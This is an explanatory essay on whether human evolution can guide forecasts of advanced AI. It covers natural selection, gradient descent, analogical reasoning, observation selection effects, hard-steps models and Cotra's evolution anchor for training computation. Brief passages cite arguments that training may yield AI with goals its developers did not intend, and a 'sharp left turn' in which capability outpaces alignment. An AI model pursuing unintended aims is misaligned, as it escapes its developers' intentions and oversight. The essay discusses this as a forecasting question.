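# Human evolution as a guide to forecasting advanced AI

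## The comparison and the conclusions drawn from it

People who forecast artificial intelligence often reason from human evolution. Over several million years, a lineage of apes became a species that does science and builds computers, without any engineer designing it. The question is what, if anything, this history tells us about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all intellectual tasks. Forecasters turn to evolution partly because they have so few precedents. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, says he uses the comparison because evolution is the only example we have of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence inside it.

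### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that increase reproduction become more common over generations. Organisms differ, partly because mutation and sexual reproduction give them different genes, and some of these differences affect how many offspring they leave. The offspring inherit the genes, so variants that helped become slightly more common in the next generation, and the process repeats. Selection depends only on a variant's current effects, so a mutation that would be useful only in combination with others that have not happened yet has no advantage.

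Evolution can be seen as a search through possible designs. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, thought it essentially the same process as technological progress, since both try many possibilities, select the best, and combine successes from different lines. He also explained how such a search can produce something as complicated as an animal. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. To put figures on his point, twenty parts with ten options each allow 10^20 designs, far too many to try. A search that settles five parts at a time has only about 4 × 10^5 combinations to test, plus a smaller number for fitting the four finished groups together. The resulting design is bulkier and less efficient than the best possible one. In Moravec's account, life on Earth went through such stages, from atoms and amino acids through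 proteins, cells and organs to whole animals.

Selection acts on brains only through genes, which can hold only a limited amount of information. The human genome has 3 billion DNA bases at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, his October 2025 podcast interview with a former OpenAI researcher, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that DNA cannot hold the details of every synapse. The genome has to encode a way of growing a brain that then learns for itself.

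The comparison involves two processes, one inside the other. The outer process, evolution, builds a system that then learns or searches by itself. The inner process is that learning, which a brain does over one lifetime. The AI researcher Quintin Pope describes the cycle for a typical animal species in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A new generation appears, and its members learn throughout their lives, collectively taking many billions of learning steps. Then they die, everything they learned is lost, and differences in reproductive success slightly shift the balance of traits. Humans avoid some of this loss by teaching one another.

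### How developers make an AI system

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network: a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers begin with random values. In the first stage, pretraining, they run the network over text that people have written and have it predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program measures the error, works out for every parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced it, and moves them all a small step in the direction that helps. In symbols:

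θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the measured error, ∇L for the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and η for the step size. This method is called gradient descent. Developers repeat the step over a very large amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, according to Patel.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and an automatic checker or another model scores the attempts. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pretraining has to come first, as Karpathy learned from an early OpenAI project that tried to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward to learn from. A model pretrained on a great deal of human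 writing succeeds often enough to learn from the rewards.

Gradient descent and natural selection both change a system's internals according to how well its outward behaviour scores, without any understanding of what they are building. Jacob Buckman makes a stronger claim in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He writes that, given a few assumptions, the expected change in any trait under evolution follows the gradient of fitness, and that computing the gradient directly is just a vastly more efficient way to get the same update.

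Evolution and AI training still differ greatly. Selection alters a genome that later grows a brain, while gradient descent alters the working network itself. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* estimates that natural selection added only a handful of bits of information to our ancestors' genome per generation, whereas gradient descent computes a correction for every parameter with each batch of text. (This piece is from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.) Language models also learn from the writing of an intelligent species, and evolution had no comparable source.

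It is also unclear which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. Karpathy describes pretraining as "crappy evolution", a practical way to produce a system with built-in knowledge and skill. Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. A trained model also has something like an inner learning process, since it can pick up a new pattern from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) instead attributes selection to human researchers, whose intuitions, benchmarks and peer review determine which network designs survive.

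### What people infer

Forecasters draw at least six conclusions from the comparison.

- Engineers can build human-level intelligence, because a process with no intelligence or foresight has already done it, an argument that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shares with Moravec.
- The computation that nervous systems performed over our evolutionary past sets a rough ceiling on what it would cost to build such a mind, as Ajeya Cotra proposed in her 2020 forecast for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.
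- Human minds are slow and error-prone because evolution is slow and made them recently, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we may be the "stupidest possible" species able to start a technological civilisation.
- The limits of human brains do not bind machines, and Chalmers for one thinks it unlikely that human thought comes close to what physics allows.
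- Apes became humans quickly, so AI may jump too, as in the "sharp left turn" that Soares predicts, a sudden and general gain in an AI's capabilities that its alignment (the fit between its aims and its developers' intentions) does not keep up with.
- Evolution selected humans for reproduction and got people who use condoms, so training is likely to produce AI systems with aims their developers did not intend, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book.

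These conclusions require very different degrees of similarity between human evolution and AI development. One instance is enough to show that something is possible. But to predict what resources advanced AI will require, how quickly it will arrive or what goals it will have, a forecaster needs AI development to share the factors that determined these things in human evolution.

### When an analogy supports a prediction

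Philosophers of science usually describe this kind of reasoning as an inference from a source to a target. The two resemble each other in some known respects, the source has a further feature, and the arguer infers that the target has it too. It is a mistake to judge such an argument by counting resemblances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

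In 1966, Mary Hesse required a causal link between the features that the two things share and the feature that the arguer predicts. She also ruled out an analogy once investigators had shown that the target lacked something essential to the causal story. Scientists developed the theory of heat conduction by treating heat like a flowing fluid. On Hesse's view, that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow. In 2010, Paul Bartha recast the requirements as two tests. There must be a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the predicted one, and there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy. A disanalogy is a difference between the two things that bears on the conclusion.

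An analogy supports a prediction when whatever caused the result in the first case is likely to be present in the second.

The rule is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and predicted a thirteenth, that metal points would attract it. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve and the thirteenth. But he ended his note by calling for an experiment to test the prediction. A forecaster cannot run such a test on a superintelligence without building one, and so must rely more on knowing the causes.

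Hesse's idea of an essential difference also needs correcting because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, which differences are essential depends on the conclusion. Gradient descent's direct access to every parameter might undermine a prediction about AI goals without weakening the claim that intelligence can be built. Modest conclusions are also easier to support. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that because the other planets resemble Earth, it was "not unreasonable" to suppose them inhabited. The philosopher Susan Stebbing later found this argument suggestive because it claims so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because so much that might matter about the planets was unknown. An argument can show that a hypothesis is worth considering without showing that it is probable, and readers of evolutionary arguments about AI often disagree because some have the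 first standard in mind and others the second.

Flight is the stock example. Moravec wrote that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility" of heavier-than-air flight before people managed it. They were good evidence because a wing moving through air generates lift by the same physics whether it is made of feathers or aluminium. They were a poor guide to how fast aeroplanes could go, because a bird's speed depends on the power of its muscles and on a body that must also feed and breed. Aeroplanes have engines and don't share those constraints, and airliners cruise several times faster than any bird in level flight. Birds also gave no indication of when aeroplanes would arrive, since they had been flying for more than 100 million years when the Wright brothers took off in 1903. Moravec thought the hard part was the ratio of power to weight, and joked that with enough power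 a shingle will fly. Someone trying to forecast the aeroplane in 1890 would have learned more from studying engines than from studying birds.

### Fifty years of the argument

Moravec argued hopefully in 1976 that intelligence need not be so hard to construct, since it had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals. The comparison took on a darker use in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated, among other things, the likelihood of a sudden AI takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky imagines a believer and a sceptic who have seen evolution but never a mind, and who disagree about whether brains will change much. The value of such comparisons was already in dispute. The volume by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues that collects the exchange includes Hanson's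 "Abstraction, Not Analogy" and Yudkowsky's "Whence Your Abstractions?" In 2010 Chalmers set out the case for feasibility in numbered premises. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, then pointed out that every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere. Bostrom's 2014 book brought these ideas to many more readers. Once language models arrived, the dispute shifted to training. Yudkowsky and Soares put evolution at the centre of their 2025 case about AI goals, though the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against looser comparisons, such as ranking the chatbots of early 2023 with insects or lizards. By contrast, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggested that evolution and intelligence might be equivalent at some higher level. Karpathy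 told Patel that year that "we're not building animals". In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that language models are blank slates in ways humans are not, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

*The evolution argument sucks*, a recent critique, questions whether anyone still needs the comparison. It grants that in 2005 a broad analogy with evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess, but researchers can now examine trained systems and see how they behave on inputs unlike their training data. Still citing evolution, it argues, is like estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all wars while ignoring what one knows about that war. This is a strong objection to using evolution to predict how current training methods behave. It is weaker for systems far beyond the current ones, because the direct evidence must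 also be extrapolated, from weaker systems to stronger ones.

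## Does evolution show that human-level intelligence can be engineered?

Evolution has produced several kinds of intelligent animal, and Moravec wrote that their existence "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". Chalmers later put the argument into two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, people can build it before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries, barring a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop the work.

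The conclusion covers only human-level intelligence. Evolution has not produced a species more intelligent than ours, so Chalmers had to argue separately for intelligence beyond the human level.

### The premises

The argument depends almost entirely on Chalmers's second premise. He supported it by arguing that evolution works without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be much faster. He also noted that critics could object that evolution needed an enormously complex history that nobody could reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. To make the argument clearer, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. A critic who suspects extraordinary luck must then deny the first premise instead of the second, but the suspicion is as reasonable as before.

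Shulman and Bostrom split the argument into smaller pieces and called the result the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

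It follows that engineers will build human-level AI before too long. "Non-hard" means roughly that human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life. Nothing here requires engineers to copy evolution's method. (Shulman and Bostrom also examined a version in which engineers rerun evolution on computers, and estimated that even a century of Moore's law would not supply enough computing power to do it directly.)

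They took the first premise as established and were willing to grant the fourth. The third premise is less secure than it looks. In his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gave fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for modern engineers. Evolution works through small changes in huge populations over very many generations. Engineers have theories and can plan, but they have less time and can run far fewer trials. If the engineers' way of searching suits a problem better than evolution's, then evolution's success sets an upper limit on how hard the problem is for them.

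The assumption that engineers can match evolution needs support from outside biology. Bacteria were copying themselves from simple chemicals more than 3 billion years before any engineer thought of trying, but this didn't show that engineers would find it easy. Shulman and Bostrom also noticed that someone who is optimistic enough about programmers hardly needs evolution as evidence, because they would expect such programmers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution.

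### Why a single success says little about the odds

Shulman and Bostrom spent most of their paper on the second premise. They contrasted two possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life follow it. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10^1000 ever reaches one.

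In both cases, people would look into their past and find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Lottery winners who had never heard of losing tickets would face a similar bias if they estimated the odds from their own experience.

Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which evolved on Earth in bats and dolphins. We can sensibly infer that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve, because we could easily have found ourselves on a planet without it. The same reasoning does not apply to intelligence, because nobody could have found themselves on a planet where intelligence had failed to evolve.

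Even if Hard Intelligence were true, engineers could still succeed, because they have working brains to study, however lucky the brains' origin. Chalmers took roughly this position in his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper. He still thought the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously, but gave it a "secondary role" behind the argument that engineers could eventually simulate a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. He was less troubled by the objection that evolution's history is too complex to recreate, since engineers need only a process that is similar in the relevant way, which might take a quite different route.

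### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about how much people should infer from the fact that they exist, and the two main answers lead to opposite conclusions about evolution. Shulman and Bostrom explained these answers with a thought experiment.

Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts one in each of rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people and puts one in each of rooms 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. How did the coin land?

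The Self-Sampling Assumption is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of some set of observers, called the reference class. Suppose the class is everyone in the rooms. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms; after tails, only 10 people in 1,000 are. So the probability of heads, once you know your room, is

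(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101

or about 99%.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Before looking at the room number, you multiply each outcome's probability by the number of people it creates. This gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 for heads and 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 for tails, so tails is 100 times as likely. The room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, which cancels the first effect and leaves each outcome at 50%.

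Shulman supported the second rule with a more everyday case. A radio show tosses a coin and phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. But people the show doesn't call still exist and can notice that they weren't called, unlike people God doesn't create. The two sides disagree mostly about whether this difference matters.

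The rooms in this example correspond to planets. On the Self-Sampling Assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, however hard that is. The fact that humans evolved therefore gives no reason to prefer the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily or the hypothesis that it rarely does. Other traits still provide evidence. If one hypothesis says that sonar evolved on 1% of inhabited planets and another says that it evolved on all of them, finding sonar on Earth multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis relative to the first by 100.

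Under the Self-Indication Assumption, someone who began undecided should consider Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it yields that many times more planets with people like us. Evidence can barely change this conclusion. Even if biologists discovered facts that made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, Non-hard Intelligence would still be 10^976 times as likely.

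Even under the second rule, there are limits on how easily intelligence could evolve. If it usually appeared in a planet's first billion years, few observers would find themselves on a planet where it took 4.5 billion, as it did here. If civilisations were common and spread between the stars, one might have reached Earth before humans evolved. Allowing for such complications, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one planet in 10^1000.

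Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the Self-Indication Assumption, and anyone who accepts it has a strong case for the second premise. But it implies that anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that this world is the real one. The assumption can also outweigh almost any discovery in biology, which makes it an uncomfortable basis for an engineering forecast. It seems wiser to assess the second premise without it, using evidence that the selection effect did not guarantee we would find.

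### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Any observer who evolved human-level intelligence will find that each innovation it required happened at least once among the observer's own ancestors, however hard it was to evolve. The same innovation need not appear in other branches of the tree of life, so when separate lineages evolve similar abilities independently (convergent evolution), this is evidence that the abilities are not terribly hard to evolve.

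The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and was also an ancestor of earthworms. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal visually and use tools. The human line split from that of crows and ravens about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a food bucket out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors.

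The brains of birds and mammals also differ in structure. Mammals do much of their higher processing in the neocortex, a mostly six-layered sheet of neurons. Birds have no such sheet, and crows do similar processing in a region made up largely of clusters of neurons. This difference in structure suggests that birds and mammals evolved their similar abilities at least partly separately, although both kinds of brain evolved from a forebrain that their common ancestor had.

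Octopuses and crows can learn, remember and use tools, which makes it much less likely that any of these abilities was the main barrier to human intelligence. That was a reasonable suspicion before anyone knew what these animals could do, so the evidence from them lowers the total probability that intelligence is hard to produce.

These examples don't rule out several other possibilities. A crow's brain may produce clever behaviour by methods that could never be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program can beat any person at chess and be useless for everything else. The animals also share ancestors, and may have inherited something from them that made intelligence easier to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom drew a comparison with eyes, which evolved in many lineages with very different anatomies. All eyes use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the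 wormlike common ancestor already had. That ancestor may also have had some obscure genetic or cellular feature that later made large brains possible, and evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce it. Shulman and Bostrom also said that nervous systems evolved only once. They thought it somewhat plausible that early neurons involved a serious hidden design problem, though computer models of single neurons have predicted their behaviour impressively well.

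The largest gap in the evidence from convergent evolution is at the human level, since no other lineage has produced anything clearly equal to human intelligence. This would count heavily against the second premise if another species had had a fair chance to get there, but the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. Humans occupy the niche of dominant tool-user and have caused mass extinctions, and all other hominins are extinct. Convergent evolution is therefore good evidence about the stretch from primitive nervous systems to crows and elephants, but weak evidence about what came before or after.

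### Hard steps and the time left on Earth

The timing of human evolution is another clue. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the warming Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way from Earth's formation to that point.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of human evolution suggests intelligence is hard to evolve. Nobody can calculate from biology how long intelligence typically takes, so it could take far less time than a planet stays habitable, far more, or about the same. If it typically took far less, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. It would be a coincidence for the two times to be about the same, since one depends on genes and the other on the physics of stars. Carter therefore favoured the view that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet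 stays habitable, so observers exist only on the few planets where it happened unusually quickly.

Carter explained the delay by hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the period in which a planet can support life. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) illustrates the idea with dice. Rolling two sixes in a row takes 42 throws on average, so it is easy if you have hundreds of throws but counts as hard if you have only a dozen.

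Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and that step i, once its turn comes, has a constant small chance λ_i of happening in each unit of time. The chance that a single such step happens within time t is 1 − e^(−λ_i t), which is very nearly λ_i t when the step is hard. For all n steps to happen by time t, in the right order, the chance is about

λ_1 λ_2 … λ_n × t^n / n!

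where n! appears because only one of the n! possible orders will do. Observers exist only on planets where all the steps happen before the habitable period ends, at time T. Dividing the chance of finishing by t by the chance of finishing by T gives the chance of finishing by t among those planets:

P(finished by t, given finished by T) = (t/T)^n

The difficulties λ_i cancel out, leaving the same probability as that of n darts, thrown at random along a line of length T, all landing within the first length t. On average, the farthest dart lands n/(n + 1) of the way along the line.

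Shulman and Bostrom used Robin Hanson's calculations with 1.1 billion habitable years remaining, so t is 4.5 billion years and T is 5.6 billion. For seven hard steps (n = 7), the formula gives (4.5/5.6)^7 ≈ 0.216. This means about 22% of the planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did, close to Hanson's figure of 21%. Other values of n give the following figures.

| Hard steps | Average arrival (billion years) | Chance of arriving by 4.5 billion years |
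|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 65% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 42% |
| 7 | 4.9 | 22% |
| 20 | 5.3 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 5.5 | about 1 in 3 billion |

Seven steps is somewhat unlikely but possible, and a hundred is nearly impossible. Carter originally used the Sun's whole lifetime of 10 billion years for T and got only one or two steps. He later preferred five or six, based on the shorter habitable period.

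The upper limit is the useful result for judging the prospects of AI. It is evidence against the idea that the human brain depends on hundreds of separate, wildly improbable inventions, each of which engineers would have to match. If so many steps had been needed, humans should have appeared just before the oceans boil, not as early as they did.

The timing does not, however, limit how improbable each step was. Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among burglars who succeed, the two easiest locks open noticeably faster than the rest, but the other three each take about the same time. If one lock instead took a million years on average, successful burglars would still open it in 0.2 or 0.3 hours. Earth's timetable is therefore compatible with a step of almost unlimited difficulty.

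Timing does help show where such a step could be. Suppose there were seven hard steps and human intelligence was the last. The other six would fall at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is under 1%. Timing is a much weaker constraint over the 560 million years since our common ancestor with octopuses, when the expected number of hard steps besides the last is about 0.7. Octopuses and crows provide evidence about this longer period.

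Taken together, the two kinds of evidence left Shulman with three main possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once nervous systems exist. There may be one hard step between clever animals and humans. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. Either of the last two would weaken the argument from problem difficulty.

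### Do hard steps exist?

The formula relies on simplifications, such as treating each step as permanent when an asteroid could wipe out the organisms that had taken it. Shulman and Bostrom thought that such resets would lead the simple model to underestimate the number of hard steps, but only slightly at plausible rates of catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall have since extended the model to catastrophes and dead ends in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. The results also depend on how long Earth will remain habitable. In recent models, the biosphere lasts another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. The chance of arriving so early after seven hard steps is about 25% at the low end of that range and under 9% at the high end.

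Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) made a more fundamental criticism in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (*Science Advances*), proposing that there may be no hard steps at all. Carter had dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he could think of no reason for our arrival to have been greatly delayed. To geologists, a lack of oxygen is an obvious reason. The atmosphere had almost none for roughly the first half of Earth's history. Judging from the highest settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the planet's history. On this view, we arrived late because photosynthesis and geological change took billions of years to make the Earth habitable for humans.

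Advocates of hard steps usually reply that the great transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, each happened only once. Mills and colleagues answered that an event that happened only once need not have been improbable. The first organisms to make a breakthrough may crowd out later ones, or change the environment so that no others can repeat it. Earlier or parallel successes may also have died out without trace. Mills and colleagues gave the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors took in photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into something like the chloroplasts of plants. This happened about 100 million years ago, separately from the origin of plant chloroplasts, which biologists had long treated as a unique event. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, palaeontologists would almost certainly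 never have learned that such an event happened twice.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson objected that they leave two patterns unexplained: the major transitions are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is about the same as the time remaining. He called the second a remarkable coincidence unless there were several hard steps. By Mills and colleagues' own count, the gaps between the five most popular candidates average 0.84 billion years, and about a billion years remain. This is reasonable but not very strong evidence for the model, because the model allows so much random variation that it would also fit a far less even pattern, and its supporters have used even spacing as one of the criteria for choosing candidates.

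Some middle position looks likely. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, kept the hard steps but added the geological delays. After photosynthesis that releases oxygen evolved, it took about half a billion years for the gas to build up in the air. After complex cells appeared, more than a billion years passed before their descendants had transformed the planet. If Δ is the total time during which the next step could not yet happen, the average date of the last step becomes

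(nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

With Δ at 1.5 billion years and T at 5.7 billion, the best fit drops from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson also considers the version with no hard steps defensible. Astronomers may be able to test whether there were hard steps, because Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on older Earth-like planets, whereas Watson expects that astronomers will almost certainly find none produced by photosynthesis. Oxygen together with methane would be a strong sign of life, but oxygen alone would be inconclusive because it can also form without life.

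Most of this dispute has little to do with AI, because engineers do not have to invent photosynthesis or complex cells to build a computer. If those were the hard steps, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still be straightforward to engineer. The step that matters for AI is the one from clever animals to people, and Watson and his opponents disagree about how likely it was, with very little evidence. Watson considers it unlikely because only one technological species arose in the last 500 million years, though he sees no basic reason why one could not have arisen at any time in that period. Mills and colleagues reply that other animals show the beginnings of nearly every human mental ability, and that humanlike intelligence may have evolved more than once among our relatives before our own species displaced the others.

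### The argument now that AI exists

When Chalmers published his argument in 2010, evolution was the only precedent for producing human-level intelligence. He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

AI systems now do research mathematics and professional programming, and forecasters can examine these systems directly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews expert surveys, prediction markets and projections from computing trends. In the markets and the computing projections, the central estimates for when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work fall in the 2030s.

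Direct evidence of this kind also avoids the selection effect, because a civilisation could exist without its computers ever proving theorems. Even someone who rejects the Self-Indication Assumption, doubts the evidence from octopuses and thinks the last evolutionary step to human intelligence was very hard can see that engineers have reproduced a large part of what human minds do.

The success of these AI systems does not show that the second premise was right. Developers trained them on an enormous amount of human writing, which exists only because human intelligence had already evolved. If evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce the first species that writes, later engineers could benefit from that luck without repeating it. So the conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty may be true even if intelligence almost never evolves.

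Evolution is still useful evidence about abilities that machines lack. For example, animals show that the laws of physics allow a system to learn new physical skills as quickly as they do. When several distantly related lineages have an ability, it is also unlikely to have evolved through extraordinary luck. For abilities that only humans have, evolution shows that a physical system can have them, but engineers must find out how hard they are to build.

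## Forecasting AI from the computation evolution used

The fact that evolution produced intelligence does not tell engineers how much it will cost them to do the same. Some forecasters have tried to work out the cost from the same history. They treat evolution as one enormous computation, estimate its size, and ask when computers will be able to match it. The basic sum is short:

total computation = neurons alive at a time × operations per neuron per second × seconds

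Forecasters measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. A number of FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP per second is a speed. Forecasters have published estimates of both, which are easy to confuse.

The sum starts with the first neurons rather than the first life. Shulman and Bostrom reasoned that engineers can run their machines on electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers living cells, which may have taken up much of the evolutionary process. Starting there leaves out most organisms, since the world has about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other simple cells but only about 10^19 insects.

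### Replaying a billion years in one

Shulman and Bostrom assumed that every insect has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does. This is generous, because most small insects may have only a few thousand. The assumption gave them 10^24 insect neurons, which they multiplied by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10^25. Humans hardly affect the count, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.

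The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and models that divide each neuron into many compartments take up to 10,000 times more, or roughly 10^10. A model that treats groups of neurons together might need only 1 FLOP per second per neuron.

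Shulman and Bostrom then asked how fast a computer would have to be to replay a billion years of this activity in one year. It would have to run 10^9 times faster than life did, so the required speed is

- at the low end, 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP per second;
- at the high end, 10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP per second.

Shulman and Bostrom's paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The high end is right, but their own inputs imply a low end a thousand times higher, 10^34. Their claim that a century of progress would not close the gap needs this correction to be safe. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace is a 10^15-fold increase, which would just reach 10^31 but fall well short of 10^34.

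A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total computation is between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. A computer a tenth as fast could do the same computation in ten years.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra estimated the total directly in her 2020 report. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. One of her guesses was that this would take as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past had performed, on the assumption that human-designed algorithms are about as efficient as natural selection. This is the evolution anchor. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation, which has three inputs:

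- Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds.
- About 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any one time.
- The average animal's nervous system performed about 10^4 FLOP per second.

Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP. The average animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. Cotra chose it because the world's nematodes together perform about 10^25 FLOP per second, slightly more than all 7 billion humans at 10^15 each, and because there were far fewer large brains for most of our evolutionary past.

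Cotra's total is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's, although they counted insects. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates assume that simulating a neuron takes little computation. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure for a nematode works out to about 33 FLOP per second for each neuron. With the most detailed neuron models, the total would be hundreds of millions of times larger.

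The evolution anchor required the most computation of the six anchors. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, gives the following medians and weights.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
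| Genome | A network as powerful as a brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes and feedback after years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The "horizon" is how much experience a system needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

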